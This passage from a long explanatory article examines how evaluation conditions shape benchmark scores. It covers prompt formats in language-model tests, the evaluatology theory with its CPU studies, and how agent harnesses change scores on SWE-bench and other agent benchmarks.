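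The prompt format also affected which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points with one format, the other had a 14% chance of leading by at least two points with a different format. The chance was the same for LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B. In 76% of the reversals for the first pair and 47% for the second, both leads were statistically significant on 1,000 questions. A test that used only one format could therefore have found a significant lead for either model.

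These reversals happened on single tasks. Rankings based on an average over many tasks, each with its own format, would probably reverse less often, because the formats' effects may partly cancel out. Averaging helps less on MMLU, since evaluators normally use one format for all 57 subjects.

Formats that worked well for one model often worked badly for another, so agreeing on a single good format would not solve the problem. The effects of changing the format were also hard to predict. When Sclar and colleagues made two small changes in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, which is what chance alone would produce.

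Their remedy, like the one Mytkowicz and colleagues used for compilers, was to vary the setup deliberately. Their program, FormatSpread, searches for the best and worst formats without testing every format on every question, so that researchers can report a range of scores instead of one number. For GPT-3.5, the search cost less than $10 per task on average. The range describes the extremes, and a user will usually get a score between them.

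### Shared code and a written standard

Another remedy is for everyone to run the same code, such as EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness. "Harness" here means scoring code, not the software that runs an AI agent. Every test comes with default settings, and users who change them can publish a short configuration file and the version number so that others can repeat the test.

When laboratories disagree about how to run a test, EleutherAI's first choice is any method that model developers have agreed on, even if the test's official code differs. Biderman and colleagues explain that outsiders cannot run many closed models in the form that the developer tested, so they can compare a new model with the published figures only by copying the developer's method.

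The program also reports a standard error by default, which estimates how much a score would change with a different sample of similar questions, but not how much it would change with another prompt.

People can train models to fit a popular default test format. Biderman and colleagues report that some did this for the Open LLM Leaderboard, fitting even the tokens that separated parts of the prompt, without making the models better at the subjects being tested.

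EleutherAI's code allows almost any setup, but OLMES, a written standard from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, prescribes one. For each of its ten multiple-choice tests, it fixes the exact prompt, five hand-picked examples and the length correction. It also requires evaluators to test each model with both answer letters and the cloze format, and to report the higher score.

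Under that last rule, two models in the same table may have answered in different formats. The rule allows this because a format that one model hasn't learned would make it look worse than it is, just as an unsuitable training recipe would for ResNet-50 or DeiT-S. Trying two formats takes little compute, unlike finding the best recipe for every network. Under OLMES, Llama2-13B scores 67.3% on ARC-Challenge and Llama3-8B scores 79.3%, close to Meta's figures and far from the near tie on Hugging Face's leaderboard.

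Gu and colleagues found that scores stayed stable when they slightly changed the wording or the examples within the general rules of the OLMES standard. They designed OLMES for multiple-choice tests of *base models*, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, so it has no rules for extracting an answer from a long reply.

The two projects also disagree about how to calculate an MMLU score. OLMES averages the scores of the 57 subjects, so each subject counts equally. Biderman and colleagues say the correct method is to average over all the questions, as the official code does, which gives more weight to subjects with more questions. They put the effect at several percentage points, while Gu and colleagues found that it usually made little difference.

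### From probabilities to written answers

By mid-2024, models had caught up with the human baseline on MMLU, and some showed signs of having seen test questions in training. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* gives these as reasons for moving the leaderboard to harder tests. One of the new tests was MATH, a set of competition problems where the model writes out a solution and the scoring code has to find the final answer in it.

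That step soon caused trouble. In July 2024 the user invalid-access pointed out in *What's up with the MATH Lvl 5 score on HF Open LLM* that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, then a leading open model, had scored only 2.72% on the hardest problems. The leaderboard later showed 31%. A leaderboard staff member, replying to MaziyarPanahi in *Llama-3.1 70B Math Hard doesn't match its dataset*, explained that Meta had helped them find a fault in the code that read the answers. They had corrected the scores without rerunning the models, because the written solutions were the same. The fault appears to explain the whole difference of about 28 points, which is larger than any of the gaps in the MMLU inquiry.

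Hugging Face has since archived the leaderboard, after testing more than 11,000 models. Scoring written answers also suits newer models that reason at length before they reply, because comparing the probabilities of letters straight after the question would skip the reasoning. The score then depends on other settings, such as the reasoning effort, temperature, number of attempts and maximum reply length. Google's use of 32 attempts in 2023 was an early case where extra computation at test time changed which model came first.

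The formatting experiments of 2023 did not include such models, so their large gaps are weak evidence about how much a colon in the prompt affects scores today. Newer models may well be better at ignoring formatting. But scoring written answers did not make the 2023 models less sensitive to it. When Sclar and colleagues compared the probabilities of the possible answers, 11% of single formatting changes shifted accuracy by at least five points. When they checked the start of the model's written answer instead, 24% did.

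## 2024 to 2026: a formal theory of evaluation conditions, tested on CPUs

Compilers affect processor scores, training recipes affect image-recognition scores, and prompts affect language-model scores, but researchers mostly dealt with these problems one field at a time. In March 2024, Jianfeng Zhan, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and his colleagues proposed a single theory, evaluatology, to cover all of them, along with drug trials and social policies. In the preface to a later book from BenchCouncil, the research organisation behind the theory, Zhan writes that he realised in 2021 that benchmarks had no rigorous methodology. He credits that realisation to a lecture by Kai Li, one of the creators of ImageNet.

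### The five parts of a condition

Zhan and colleagues divide an evaluation condition into five parts, from the most abstract to the most concrete:

C = E′ × E × A′ × A × S

The multiplication signs mean that C contains every combination of the parts. For example, a test with 3 inputs, 2 compilers and 4 memory sizes has 24 possible conditions. The table applies the scheme to a chess program in SPEC CPU, where the subject is the processor, and to ImageNet, where the subject is the network architecture.

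| Part | SPEC CPU | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Problem (E′) | Find a good move in a chess position | Name the main object in a photograph |
| Instance (E) | The positions that SPEC supplies | The labelled photographs |
| Algorithm (A′) | The program's search method | The training method and the way of choosing five guesses |
| Implementation (A) | The source code, compiled with particular flags | The team's training and testing code |
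| Support system (S) | Memory, disk and operating system | Chips, libraries and operating system |

SPEC fixes the first three parts and half of the fourth, because it supplies the source code but lets the tester choose the compiler. ImageNet fixes only the first two.

### When two scores are comparable

The theory starts from five axioms, two of which bear directly on published scores. According to the *traceability* axiom, if the same subject gets two different scores, a difference in the evaluation conditions explains why. According to the *comparability* axiom, the scores of different subjects are comparable when the evaluation conditions are equivalent.

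The other three concern what a score means. One is that a score combining several measurements either has a physical meaning or is defined only by its formula, as SPEC's geometric mean is. Another is that a well-defined subject has a true score under a well-defined condition. The last is that scores from samples of a population of conditions converge on the true score for the whole population.

Zhan and colleagues tested one Intel processor, the Xeon Gold 5120T, with several benchmark suites. On SPEC programs that run the gcc compiler, it scored 21.6 in CPU2006, 4.8 in the CPU2017 speed test and 105.0 in the CPU2017 throughput test. The scores differ because the test conditions differ. For example, CPU2006 and CPU2017 have different reference machines, and the throughput test ran 56 copies of the program and multiplied the score by 56. Scores on different scales shouldn't be expected to agree,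 but the researchers present the gaps as a sign that CPU testing needs a better theory.

The traceability axiom is close to true by definition, since the condition includes everything that a tester applies to the subject. It implies that a cause exists, but testers may not find it; few would have suspected link order, for example. To find causes, Zhan and colleagues suggest varying each part of the condition slightly and measuring how much the score changes.

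The comparability axiom depends on what "equivalent" means. Informally, two conditions are equivalent when their corresponding parts match at every level. Formally, two sets of conditions are equivalent if and only if there is a *bijection* between them, a rule that pairs every member of each set with exactly one member of the other. Full equivalence often can't be achieved, so the theory also defines *least equivalent* conditions, which need a bijection only between their problems and instances.

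A bijection between two finite sets guarantees only that they have the same number of members, so a test built on 1,000 photographs and one built on 1,000 chess positions could count as equivalent under the formal definition. The definition can also contradict itself. If one benchmark runs 2 problems on 3 machines and another runs 3 problems on 2 machines, both have six conditions and are therefore fully equivalent, yet they fail the weaker "least equivalent" standard because they have different numbers of problems.

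A useful definition would require the pairing to preserve something. For example, it could require every subject *u* to get the same score under a condition *c* and under its partner β(*c*):

score(*u*, *c*) = score(*u*, β(*c*))

This gap in the theory does not undermine its main practical advice, which is to test every subject under the same conditions.

The theory's name for a controlled test is a *reference evaluation model*. The tester changes one variable at a time and holds the others constant. With the two invented papers, that would mean testing model A under condition Y. Changing one variable at a time from a single starting point would miss interactions, such as a compiler flag that helps one chip and hurts another. But the theory's cost formula implies a test of every combination:

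cost = μ × |K₁| × |K₂| × … × |Kₙ|

Here |K₁| is the number of options for the first variable, and so on, and μ is a constant. A full grid like this would reveal interactions between variables, but the number of combinations to test grows quickly. Ten variables with four options each give more than a million.

BenchCouncil's *The Science of Evaluation* later restated the axioms in terms of cause and effect. It renamed the subject the "evaluated object", and the aim is to find that object's effect on an "affected object", such as a chip's effect on a computer or a drug's effect on a patient.

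### The charges against ImageNet and SPEC CPU

Zhan and colleagues make three charges against ImageNet in particular:

- It has no explicit definition of the problem, only a set of labelled photographs that may be biased.
- It relies on an unverified assumption that its photographs resemble those in the real world.
- Researchers use its scores to draw conclusions about images in general without knowing the confidence level or interval.

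They also argue that most CPU and AI benchmarks leave equivalent conditions undefined and omit the support system without explaining when that is safe. Most, they add, also have no method for removing confounding and are designed without asking how large an error their users can accept. In their view, SPEC CPU concentrates on reference code, metrics and a reference machine and neglects the rest.

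The criticism that ImageNet scores are confounded is fair, because a new training recipe alone added five points to ResNet-50's score. The concern that ImageNet's photographs are unrepresentative matters less for rankings, because networks kept nearly the same order when tested on new photographs. The criticism that SPEC CPU omits the support system is only partly right, because testers must disclose that system and SPEC presents its scores as measures of whole systems.

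### One chip with many scores

BenchCouncil's researchers then measured how much the undefined conditions matter. In *Achieving Consistent and Comparable CPU Evaluation*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2024) held five things constant: the Intel chip, the 43 programs of CPU2017, the largest official inputs, the O3 compiler setting and the use of 56 copies or threads. The rest of the system varied across 16 configurations. Some results came from their own tests and others from SPEC's website.

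Wang, Fan and colleagues reported a similar experiment in *Inference of Component Effect on System Performance* (May 2026). It covered three compilers, several versions of the Linux kernel, memory from 64 to 768 gibibytes and different disks. The table shows how much one chip's scores varied in each study. Integer programs include compilers and chess, while floating-point programs are mostly scientific and graphics calculations.

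| | 2024 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Least sensitive program | 4.01% | 12.16% |
| Most sensitive program | 231.27% | 436.80% |
| Overall score: floating-point, throughput | 43.22% | 84.54% |
| Overall score: integer, throughput | 58.01% | 88.13% |
| Overall score: floating-point, speed | 71.63% | 119.27% |
| Overall score: integer, speed | 141.66% | 144.46% |

If these percentages compare the highest score with the lowest, the most sensitive program in 2026 scored more than five times as high in its best configuration as in its worst.

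But the gap between two extremes can be much larger than the gap between two typical results. If nine configurations score 100 and a tenth scores 50, the spread is 100%, yet 36 of the 45 possible pairs have identical scores. Adding configurations can widen a spread but never narrow it, so the larger spreads from 2026 do not mean that scores have become less stable. Companies also have little reason to publish scores from the worst configurations.

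### How much of the variation comes from the chip

The 2026 study also compared the Intel chip with the Kunpeng 920, which uses the ARM instruction set. The researchers used *analysis of variance*, which divides the total variation in a set of scores among its sources. They ran the analysis first with the rest of the system varying and then with a fixed setup.

| Source of variation | Rest of the system varies | Rest of the system fixed |
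|---|---|---|
| Chip | 0.09% | 1.38% |
| Program | 78.57% | 84.89% |
| Interaction between chip and program | 8.14% | 13.58% |
| Unexplained | 13.19% | 0.15% |
| F value for the chip (value needed) | 2.46 (6.71) | 1,577.66 (6.78) |

The F value shows whether the chip's effect stands out from the unexplained variation. With two chips, it is

F = chip's share ÷ (unexplained share ÷ d)

Here d depends on the number of repeat measurements. The published figures for the first analysis fit d = 344, which 43 programs on two chips would give with five measurements of each program on each chip. F is then 0.0944 ÷ (13.1911 ÷ 344), or 2.46, too low for the chip to pass. The figures for the second analysis fit d = 172, or three measurements of each program on each chip, and the chip passes easily.

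Wang and colleagues treat the second result as evidence that their list of conditions is complete, but it is weak evidence. If nothing changes between repeats, little can cause unexplained variation. The test therefore cannot detect a condition that stays the same throughout, even though such a condition can bias the result, as link order did in the 2009 experiments.

Most of the variation is between programs, which get very different scores on any machine, so the chip's share can be small even if chips matter. Comparing the chip's share with the interaction between chip and program is more informative. In the second analysis, the interaction is about ten times as large as the chip's share, so the gap between these two chips depends heavily on the program.

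### Averaging over many conditions

The 2026 study borrows its remedy from causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect. Researchers in that field draw diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. If buyers of one chip also tend to use a better compiler, part of the link between chip and score runs through the compiler, along what statisticians call a *backdoor path*. *Backdoor adjustment* blocks the path by comparing the chips under each configuration and then averaging:

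E(*c*) = Σₓ P(*x*) × OE(*c*, *x*)

OE(*c*, *x*) is the performance of the whole system with chip *c* and configuration *x*, and P(*x*) is that configuration's share of the population of interest. The effect of switching chips is the difference between the two chips' average OE, weighted by P(*x*).

Which chip is faster on average depends on P(*x*), so two correct comparisons can favour different chips. Suppose chip A takes 100 seconds with few threads and 60 with many, while chip B takes 110 and 50. For a user who runs few threads 80% of the time, A averages 92 seconds and B averages 98. For a user who does so 20% of the time, A averages 68 seconds and B averages 62.

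The formula also needs results for both chips under every configuration that counts, so it cannot rescue the comparison between the two invented papers.

The 2024 study shows how to estimate such an average without running all of the roughly one billion combinations. Wang and colleagues used *stratified random sampling*, treating each of the 43 programs as a separate group, or stratum. In each round, they randomly picked for every program an input up to five times the size of SPEC's largest, one of three compiler settings and one of 131 thread counts. After 32 rounds they had 1,376 configurations. They ran each configuration on both chips and subtracted one running time from the other.

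The 2026 study gives the formula for a confidence interval around the average difference:

average ± *t* × *s* ÷ √*n*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the differences, *n* is the number of configurations, and *t* depends on the confidence level. In the 2024 study, the ARM chip took an average of 23.9 seconds longer on one gcc program, with a 95% confidence interval from −7.8 to 55.6 seconds. The interval includes zero, so the sample does not show which chip is faster on average. With the settings the researchers took as SPEC's recommendation, the gap was 194.5 seconds.

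For 23 of the 43 programs, the difference under those settings fell outside the 99% interval. Wang and colleagues conclude that the settings are unrepresentative, but that does not follow, because the interval shows where the average probably lies, not where individual results lie. With 32,000 draws instead of 32, the interval would be about a thirtieth as wide, and nearly every individual configuration would fall outside it.

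They subtracted running times instead of dividing them because ordinary averages of the ratios gave contradictory results. On the floating-point throughput programs, each chip looked slower when the other was the baseline. The 2026 study avoids this by using a geometric mean, as SPEC does. Averaging differences in seconds also has a drawback, because it gives more weight to the programs that run longest.

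### A compiler setting that reverses the order

In the 2026 study, the Intel chip trailed the Kunpeng chip under compiler setting O1 but led under O2 and O3. The researchers then tested ten floating-point SPEC programs and ten small programs for tasks such as encryption, compression and sorting. They ran each program on 10 inputs with up to 64 threads and averaged the results. In the table, a number above 1 means the Intel chip was faster.

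| Intel performance ÷ Kunpeng performance | O1 | O2 | O3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEC programs, largest official input | 0.9338 | 1.0431 | 1.0249 |
| SPEC programs, average over inputs and threads | 0.8183 | 0.8524 | 0.8348 |
| Small programs, average over inputs and threads | 1.1477 | 1.1572 | 1.1697 |

The reversal in the top row is a minor concern by itself, because O1 optimises programs less than O2 or O3 and a company that wanted a high score would rarely choose it for a whole suite. The effect of small changes to the input is harder to dismiss. With the official input and O3, the Intel chip was 10% slower with hyper-threading on than with it off. After the researchers altered the input slightly, the chip was 7% faster with hyper-threading on.

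After averaging, the compiler setting no longer affected which chip came first, but the choice of programs did. The Kunpeng chip was about 20% faster on the SPEC programs, and the Intel chip was about 16% faster on the small ones. Wang and colleagues describe both sets of ratios as the true effect of the chips and stress how little the ratios vary with the compiler setting. A buyer would still need to know which set is more like the programs they run.

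The researchers scaled up their inputs from SPEC's official test input, which is smaller than the one used for published scores. With the test input alone, the Intel chip was 6% to 20% slower under all three compiler settings, so the smaller inputs may also explain part of the gap between the first two rows.

The group has not settled on one population of configurations. In the 2024 study, it wanted configurations that reflected real-world use. *On Meta-Evaluation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead defined the truth as an unweighted average over every combination. It found that estimates from observational data became less accurate as observations were added, because common configurations dominated the average. An average that gives more weight to common configurations is probably the better guide for someone who uses one of them.

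### Is hyper-threading a loss or a gain?

Hyper-threading is Intel's name for letting each processor core run two threads at once. The Intel machine has 28 cores, so it can run 56 threads with hyper-threading on and 28 with it off. The 2026 study first compared these two setups using the official input and found a loss of 10%.

Hyper-threading instead produced an average gain of 1.8% over 18,000 configurations, with the same number of threads in both cases. Sorting the results by number of threads explains that average.

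| Number of threads | Thread counts tested | Effect of hyper-threading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 28 | 28 | 6.5% to 13.5% slower |
| 29 to 56 | 26 | 8.6% to 21.6% faster |
| 57 to 64 | 6 | Less than 2.5% either way |

With up to 28 threads, each thread could have a core to itself, and hyper-threading only made some threads share a core. With 29 to 56 threads, the machine without hyper-threading had to keep switching between them because it couldn't run them all at once.

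The average gain of 1.8% therefore combines a clear loss at some thread counts with a clear gain at a nearly equal number of others. If the tests had stopped at 32 threads, the average would have been a loss of roughly 7%, judging by the middle of each range. The breakdown is more useful than the average because it shows that someone whose software always runs 20 threads should probably turn hyper-threading off, while someone whose software runs 40 should leave it on.

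Wang and colleagues call the 10% loss misleading because the number of threads changed along with hyper-threading, and they are right that it does not isolate the effect of hyper-threading. SPEC lets testers choose the number of threads, although Wang and colleagues write that its rules force testers to match that number to the hardware.

The 10% loss is more relevant for some users. Much of the measured gain comes from comparisons with a machine running more threads than it has cores, which a user who can set the number of threads would avoid by choosing 28. That user needs to compare the best result with hyper-threading on against the best result with it off, and neither the average nor the single comparison was designed to find those two results.

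### Confounders and effect modifiers

The 2026 study describes inputs, threads, memory and most other conditions as confounders. That is accurate for many comparisons of published scores, where the compiler and memory often change with the chip. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) gives a similar example from AI. If software sends harder prompts to larger models, the larger models look worse than they are, because prompt difficulty affects both the choice of model and the score.

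In their own grid of tests, however, the researchers ran both chips with every input and thread count. The input did not vary with the chip, so it was an effect modifier, not a confounder. Their diagram has an arrow from the input to the CPU, but "CPU" there means how the chip behaves while running a program, not which chip is in the machine.

These conditions no longer confounded the comparison, so averaging over them only summarised a gap that varied from one condition to another. An average can hide a pattern like the one for hyper-threading.

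### How many tests the method needs

In the 2026 study, the group reports that its method needed far fewer tests than a randomised trial. For each sample size, they drew 10,000 simulated samples and counted how often a 99% confidence interval contained 1.0181, the average effect of hyper-threading across all configurations.

| Method | Configurations tested | Intervals containing the right answer |
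|---|---|---|
| Group's method | 10 | 1.42% |
| Group's method | 60 | 11.73% |
| Group's method | 110 | 99.08% |
| Randomised trial | 160 | 0.06% |
| Randomised trial | 9,600 | 1.10% |
| Randomised trial | 14,000 | 98.86% |

A properly calculated 99% interval should contain the right answer about 99% of the time even with fairly small samples, because a smaller sample gives a wider interval. These very low percentages therefore suggest a problem with the interval calculation.

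Li and colleagues, from the same group, compared ten evaluation methods on eight tasks and did not find such a large advantage. When they tested two CPUs on a SPEC program, randomised trials and the group's method both exceeded 95% accuracy within 30 evaluations.

The group's method probably still needs fewer tests, because it runs both chips under each configuration, while the group's version of a randomised trial tests each configuration on only one chip. In the 2024 study, one gcc program took anywhere from 1.1 to 1,197 seconds on the same chip, depending on the configuration. If one chip gets more of the slow configurations, that can easily hide the difference between the chips. Pairing the runs prevents this imbalance, but it is a standard technique that does not depend on evaluatology, and a randomised experiment can use it too.

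### Evidence from one group

Researchers at BenchCouncil and the Chinese Academy of Sciences developed the theory and ran all the CPU experiments. The two CPU studies compare one model of Intel chip with one ARM chip. BenchCouncil has a stake in the results because it owns the journal in which Zhan and colleagues published the theory, runs a five-tier certification scheme for evaluators, and in 2026 described a platform that ranks processors using the theory.

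The basic finding has independent support. In 2009, Mytkowicz and colleagues showed that unreported settings could reverse a conclusion about compilers, though the effects they found were much smaller than those in the 2026 study. Other researchers can check much of the 2026 study because the group released its inputs and scripts, but they would need a licence for the SPEC programs.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method works less well when the set of possible conditions is small, poorly understood or inaccessible. That could be a serious limit for AI models that run only on a company's servers, where outsiders cannot change the hardware or software. They also acknowledge that some of their eight tasks used simulated data.

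They also tried the method on three language models, using 20 multiple-choice mathematics questions and 3,072 combinations of prompt settings. *Beyond Benchmarks*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, applies evaluatology to language models in more detail. It reports that evaluation choices alone can shift accuracy by up to 70% and reverse the ranking of models. One such choice is the maximum response length. A limit that cuts a model off before it reaches its answer would produce a score near zero, however capable the model is.

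## 2024 to 2026: AI agents and the effect of the harness

Answering an MMLU question takes one prompt and one reply. An agent fixing a bug may call its model dozens of times, and the harness controls everything that happens between the calls. In recent tests, changing the harness but not the model made a difference to scores that ranged from unmeasurable to 74 percentage points. Some researchers conclude that agent leaderboards rank harnesses as much as models. Others have found that models rank in the same order in every harness they tried.

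### What the harness does in one run

On SWE-bench, an agent works on a reported bug, such as a calendar program that crashes on 29 February. Anthropic explains that the agent gets a copy of the project from just before its developers fixed the bug.

The harness first builds the *context*. It sends the model the bug report, some instructions and a list of tools. The model asks to search the code for "leap year", and the harness runs the search and puts the results into the next prompt. After 30 such steps the record may be too long to send in full, so the harness has to drop or shorten something. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, write this as

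cₜ = Context(g, o₁…oₜ, μₜ)

Here cₜ is the text given to the model at step t, g is the task, o₁…oₜ are the results so far, and μₜ is whatever the harness has stored in memory. The model's next output depends on cₜ alone. If the harness has dropped the file that contains the bug from cₜ, the model has to find the file again.

The choice of *tools* matters because a model may try to use tools that the harness doesn't have. In an experiment in *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), the model Qwen3.8-27B ran in a harness called Goose. It requested nonexistent tools on 33 tasks, nearly always one named "read" or "read_file". Models in Goose are meant to read text files through the command line, which other models managed to do.

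The harness also has to *parse* each tool request, turning the model's text into a command. If the model leaves out a bracket, the harness can repair the request, reject it or prompt the model again. Harnesses can also handle *retries* differently when a command fails. If the calendar's tests time out, one harness may pass the error straight to the model, while another runs the command again first.

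Eventually the model outputs a message that the bug is fixed. The harness can accept that message or do some *checking*, for instance by running the older tests, which might reveal that the patch has broken the handling of 1 March. The harness also needs a rule for *stopping*, in case the model never finishes.

Even the way a model submits its patch can greatly change its score. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested the model GLM 5.1 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. When the model had to write out its patch as text, it resolved 19.3% of the issues, and the benchmark could not apply 69.1% of the patches, often because of details such as wrong line numbers. When the model edited the files directly and other software generated the patch from those edits, it resolved 71.2%.

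The table describes three harnesses that Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built for an experiment in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. All three stop after at most 50 steps.

| Decision | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Everything so far, up to about 200,000 tokens | Recent steps, a summary of older ones and the five most relevant, up to about 32,000 tokens | Same as Improved, plus a check every five steps for drift from the task |
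| Tools | All, with long descriptions | Only those relevant to the task, with short descriptions | Same as Improved |
| Parsing | Tolerates one malformed reply | Converts natural variations into the right format | Same as Improved, plus a validation step |
| Retries | None | Up to three, with growing pauses | Same as Improved, and also after malformed replies |
| Checking | None | Format only | A self-check after every step and full validation of the output |
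| Recovery | None | Reports the error to the model | Detects loops and contradictions and can go back up to three checkpoints |

### Large gaps for the same model

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) tested models on nine agent benchmarks, using more than one harness on some of them. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 issues, they compared SWE-Agent, a harness built for editing code, with their own general-purpose harness. SWE-Agent did better in 11 of 12 comparisons.

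Zhang, Xu and colleagues quote some of the gaps from that leaderboard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-Agent and 34% with the general-purpose harness. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. The largest gap, for o4-mini, was nearly 48 points.

These real figures could mislead in the same way as the two invented papers. If one laboratory had published Claude's 34% and another GPT-5's 46%, GPT-5 would have seemed 12 points better. The harness greatly changes the scores, but Claude leads by 22 points with either one, so testing both models with the same harness would have compared them correctly.

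On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark where agents operate websites, which harness worked better depended on the model. Claude models did better with Browser-Use, while OpenAI's did better with SeeAct.

Zheng and colleagues tested every pairing of seven harnesses and three models on 350 GitHub issues in eight groups of programming languages. They ran each pairing three times with the same task prompt and a limit of one hour per issue. They also deleted later versions of each project from its stored history, because agents could look up the real fix there. Without this step, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 8 points higher on the 300 issues they checked.

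| Harness | GLM 5.1 (%) | Qwen 3.6-flash (%) | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | 73.1 | 62.8 | 81.7 |
| OpenClaw | 71.2 | 60.9 | 79.8 |
| ZeroClaw | 69.7 | 58.3 | 76.1 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 69.1 | 56.8 | 76.5 |
| nanobot | 68.7 | 52.5 | 79.6 |
| Meta-Harness | 65.7 | 45.1 | 74.9 |
| GenericAgent | 62.9 | 38.5 | 71.5 |

Changing the harness moves the scores of GLM and DeepSeek by up to 10.2 points each and Qwen's by up to 24.3. Changing the model moves the score by 17.8 to 33.0 points, depending on the harness. The models rank in the same order with every harness, but the gap between two harnesses can depend on the model. For example, nanobot trails Hermes by 10.3 points with Qwen but only 2.1 with DeepSeek.

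An earlier version of the paper reported an effect of 27.4 points for the harness and 29.4 for the model. The harness figure came from runs of two models in five harnesses, and the model figure came from runs of nine models in a single harness. Because these were different sets of runs, the full grid is a better basis for comparing the two effects.

Yao and colleagues moved beyond coding with 300 tasks that resemble office work, such as cleaning sales data or collecting documents from applicants. A program awards partial credit for each finished part. On the 274 tasks without images or other media, they ran each of ten models once in each of seven harnesses. For nine of the models, scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. For Qwen3.8-27B, the model that repeatedly requested missing tools, they differed by 39.2 points.

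No harness was best for all ten models, but choosing a harness for each model on some of the tasks and testing the choice on others changed the average score by no more than 0.14 points compared with using one harness for all of them. Most of the apparent advantages of matching a harness to a model were therefore too weak or too unstable to be useful, at least for average scores.

*When Agents Fail* provides the strongest evidence that harnesses can change how models rank. It tested four models with each of four harnesses and ran every task four times. The table shows the average scores on LOCA-Bench, a set of 75 tasks that require planning over a long context.

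| Harness | MiniMax M3 | Kimi K2.7 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 87.0 | 54.0 | 50.7 | 36.3 |
| OpenCode | 21.0 | 27.7 | 31.0 | 21.0 |
| DeepAgents | 24.0 | 8.3 | 20.7 | 8.7 |
| Pi CLI | 12.7 | 34.3 | 29.0 | 15.0 |

MiniMax leads by 33 points with Codex CLI but comes last with Pi CLI, almost 22 points behind Kimi. Swings this large are unlikely to be due to chance, since the standard error of a score on 75 tasks is at most about 6 points. On VitaBench, however, where agents handle conversations about services, MiniMax's scores with the same four harnesses ranged only from 45.1 to 51.0.

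The paper also reports that two models switched rank on 45 SWE-bench issues when the harness changed. DeepSeek leads MiniMax by 5.6 points with Codex CLI but trails by 30.6 points with OpenCode. Only MiniMax's lead is convincing, because 5.6 points amounts to two or three issues.

### Comparisons that found little difference

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes with a success rate of 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person would need to do the work. For most measurements, METR uses two harnesses of its own, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each step, other copies propose actions, and a third group of copies rates the proposals. Triframe then carries out the highest-rated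 one.

Readers often suspected that these simple harnesses made models look worse than they are. In February 2026, METR therefore compared them with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, commercial harnesses that their makers optimise for their own models. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples (random resamples of the results). With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

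The comparison slightly favoured METR's own harnesses, because METR compared each commercial harness with whichever of its two seemed to suit the model better in preliminary tests. Claude Code and Codex are also designed for a person to check in from time to time. GPT-5 sometimes ended its work in Codex by offering to save the changes if the user wanted, although there was no user. To test whether Claude Code needed more tokens, METR raised its allowance from 8 million to 32 million, but the estimate barely changed.

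METR's test is good evidence against the suspicion that prompted it, that specialised commercial harnesses would do far better. But a result that is not significant doesn't prove that two harnesses are equally good, and METR thinks that small changes to its versions of Claude Code and Codex could moderately improve their performance.

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, pass rates differed between harnesses by 0 to 8 points. The 95% confidence intervals included zero for every difference except the largest.

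With 50 tasks, a gap of 8 points is four tasks. If two harnesses disagreed on ten of the tasks, the standard error of the gap would be about 6 points, so the study could easily miss a real effect of 5 points, but not gaps as large as those on LOCA-Bench.

The study found a much larger effect on cost, with one harness using up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. Each harness also tended to fail in its own way with both models. OpenCode, for example, tended to get stuck in idle loops until time ran out. The other studies also found cost gaps. Kapoor and colleagues report that two pairings of model and harness differed by two points in accuracy but ninefold in cost ($171 against $1,577).

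In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied much longer tasks. They gave agents 36 problems in AI research and engineering, such as making a piece of software run faster, with 2 to 12 hours for each. A program scored the results from 0 to 1. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code in Claude Code, in the independent harness OpenCode and in the harness from each model's developer, with three runs per task.

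No model's best score out of three runs changed by more than 0.035 between harnesses. Average scores over the three runs changed more. Kimi averaged 0.055 higher in its own harness than in Claude Code, and 0.046 higher in OpenCode. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.019 higher in its own harness than in Claude Code, and 0.014 higher in OpenCode. The ranking of the three models never changed. In the study's main test, which ran every model in Claude Code, Opus led GPT-5.5 by an average of 0.076, more than any of these harness effects.

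### The claim that harnesses matter more than models

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that for long tasks and leading models of similar ability, the variance due to the harness is "often comparable to or larger than" the variance due to the model. They call this the Binding Constraint Thesis.

Their theoretical argument comes from control engineering. A heater that runs at a fixed setting can't keep a room at 20 degrees, however powerful it is, because it gets no feedback about the current temperature. A thermostat supplies that feedback. Similarly, they argue, a better model makes fewer mistakes, but what happens after a mistake depends on the harness, which determines what the model sees.

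The analogy separates the harness and the model too sharply, because recovering from an error depends on both. The harness can report the error, but the model has to find a way to proceed. When Qwen called a tool that Goose didn't have, it received the same kind of feedback as other models, which recovered by using the command line.

In their own experiment, they tested three models with each of the three harnesses described earlier. They ran each pairing twice on 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified and averaged the two scores.

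| Model | Minimal (%) | Improved (%) | Full (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
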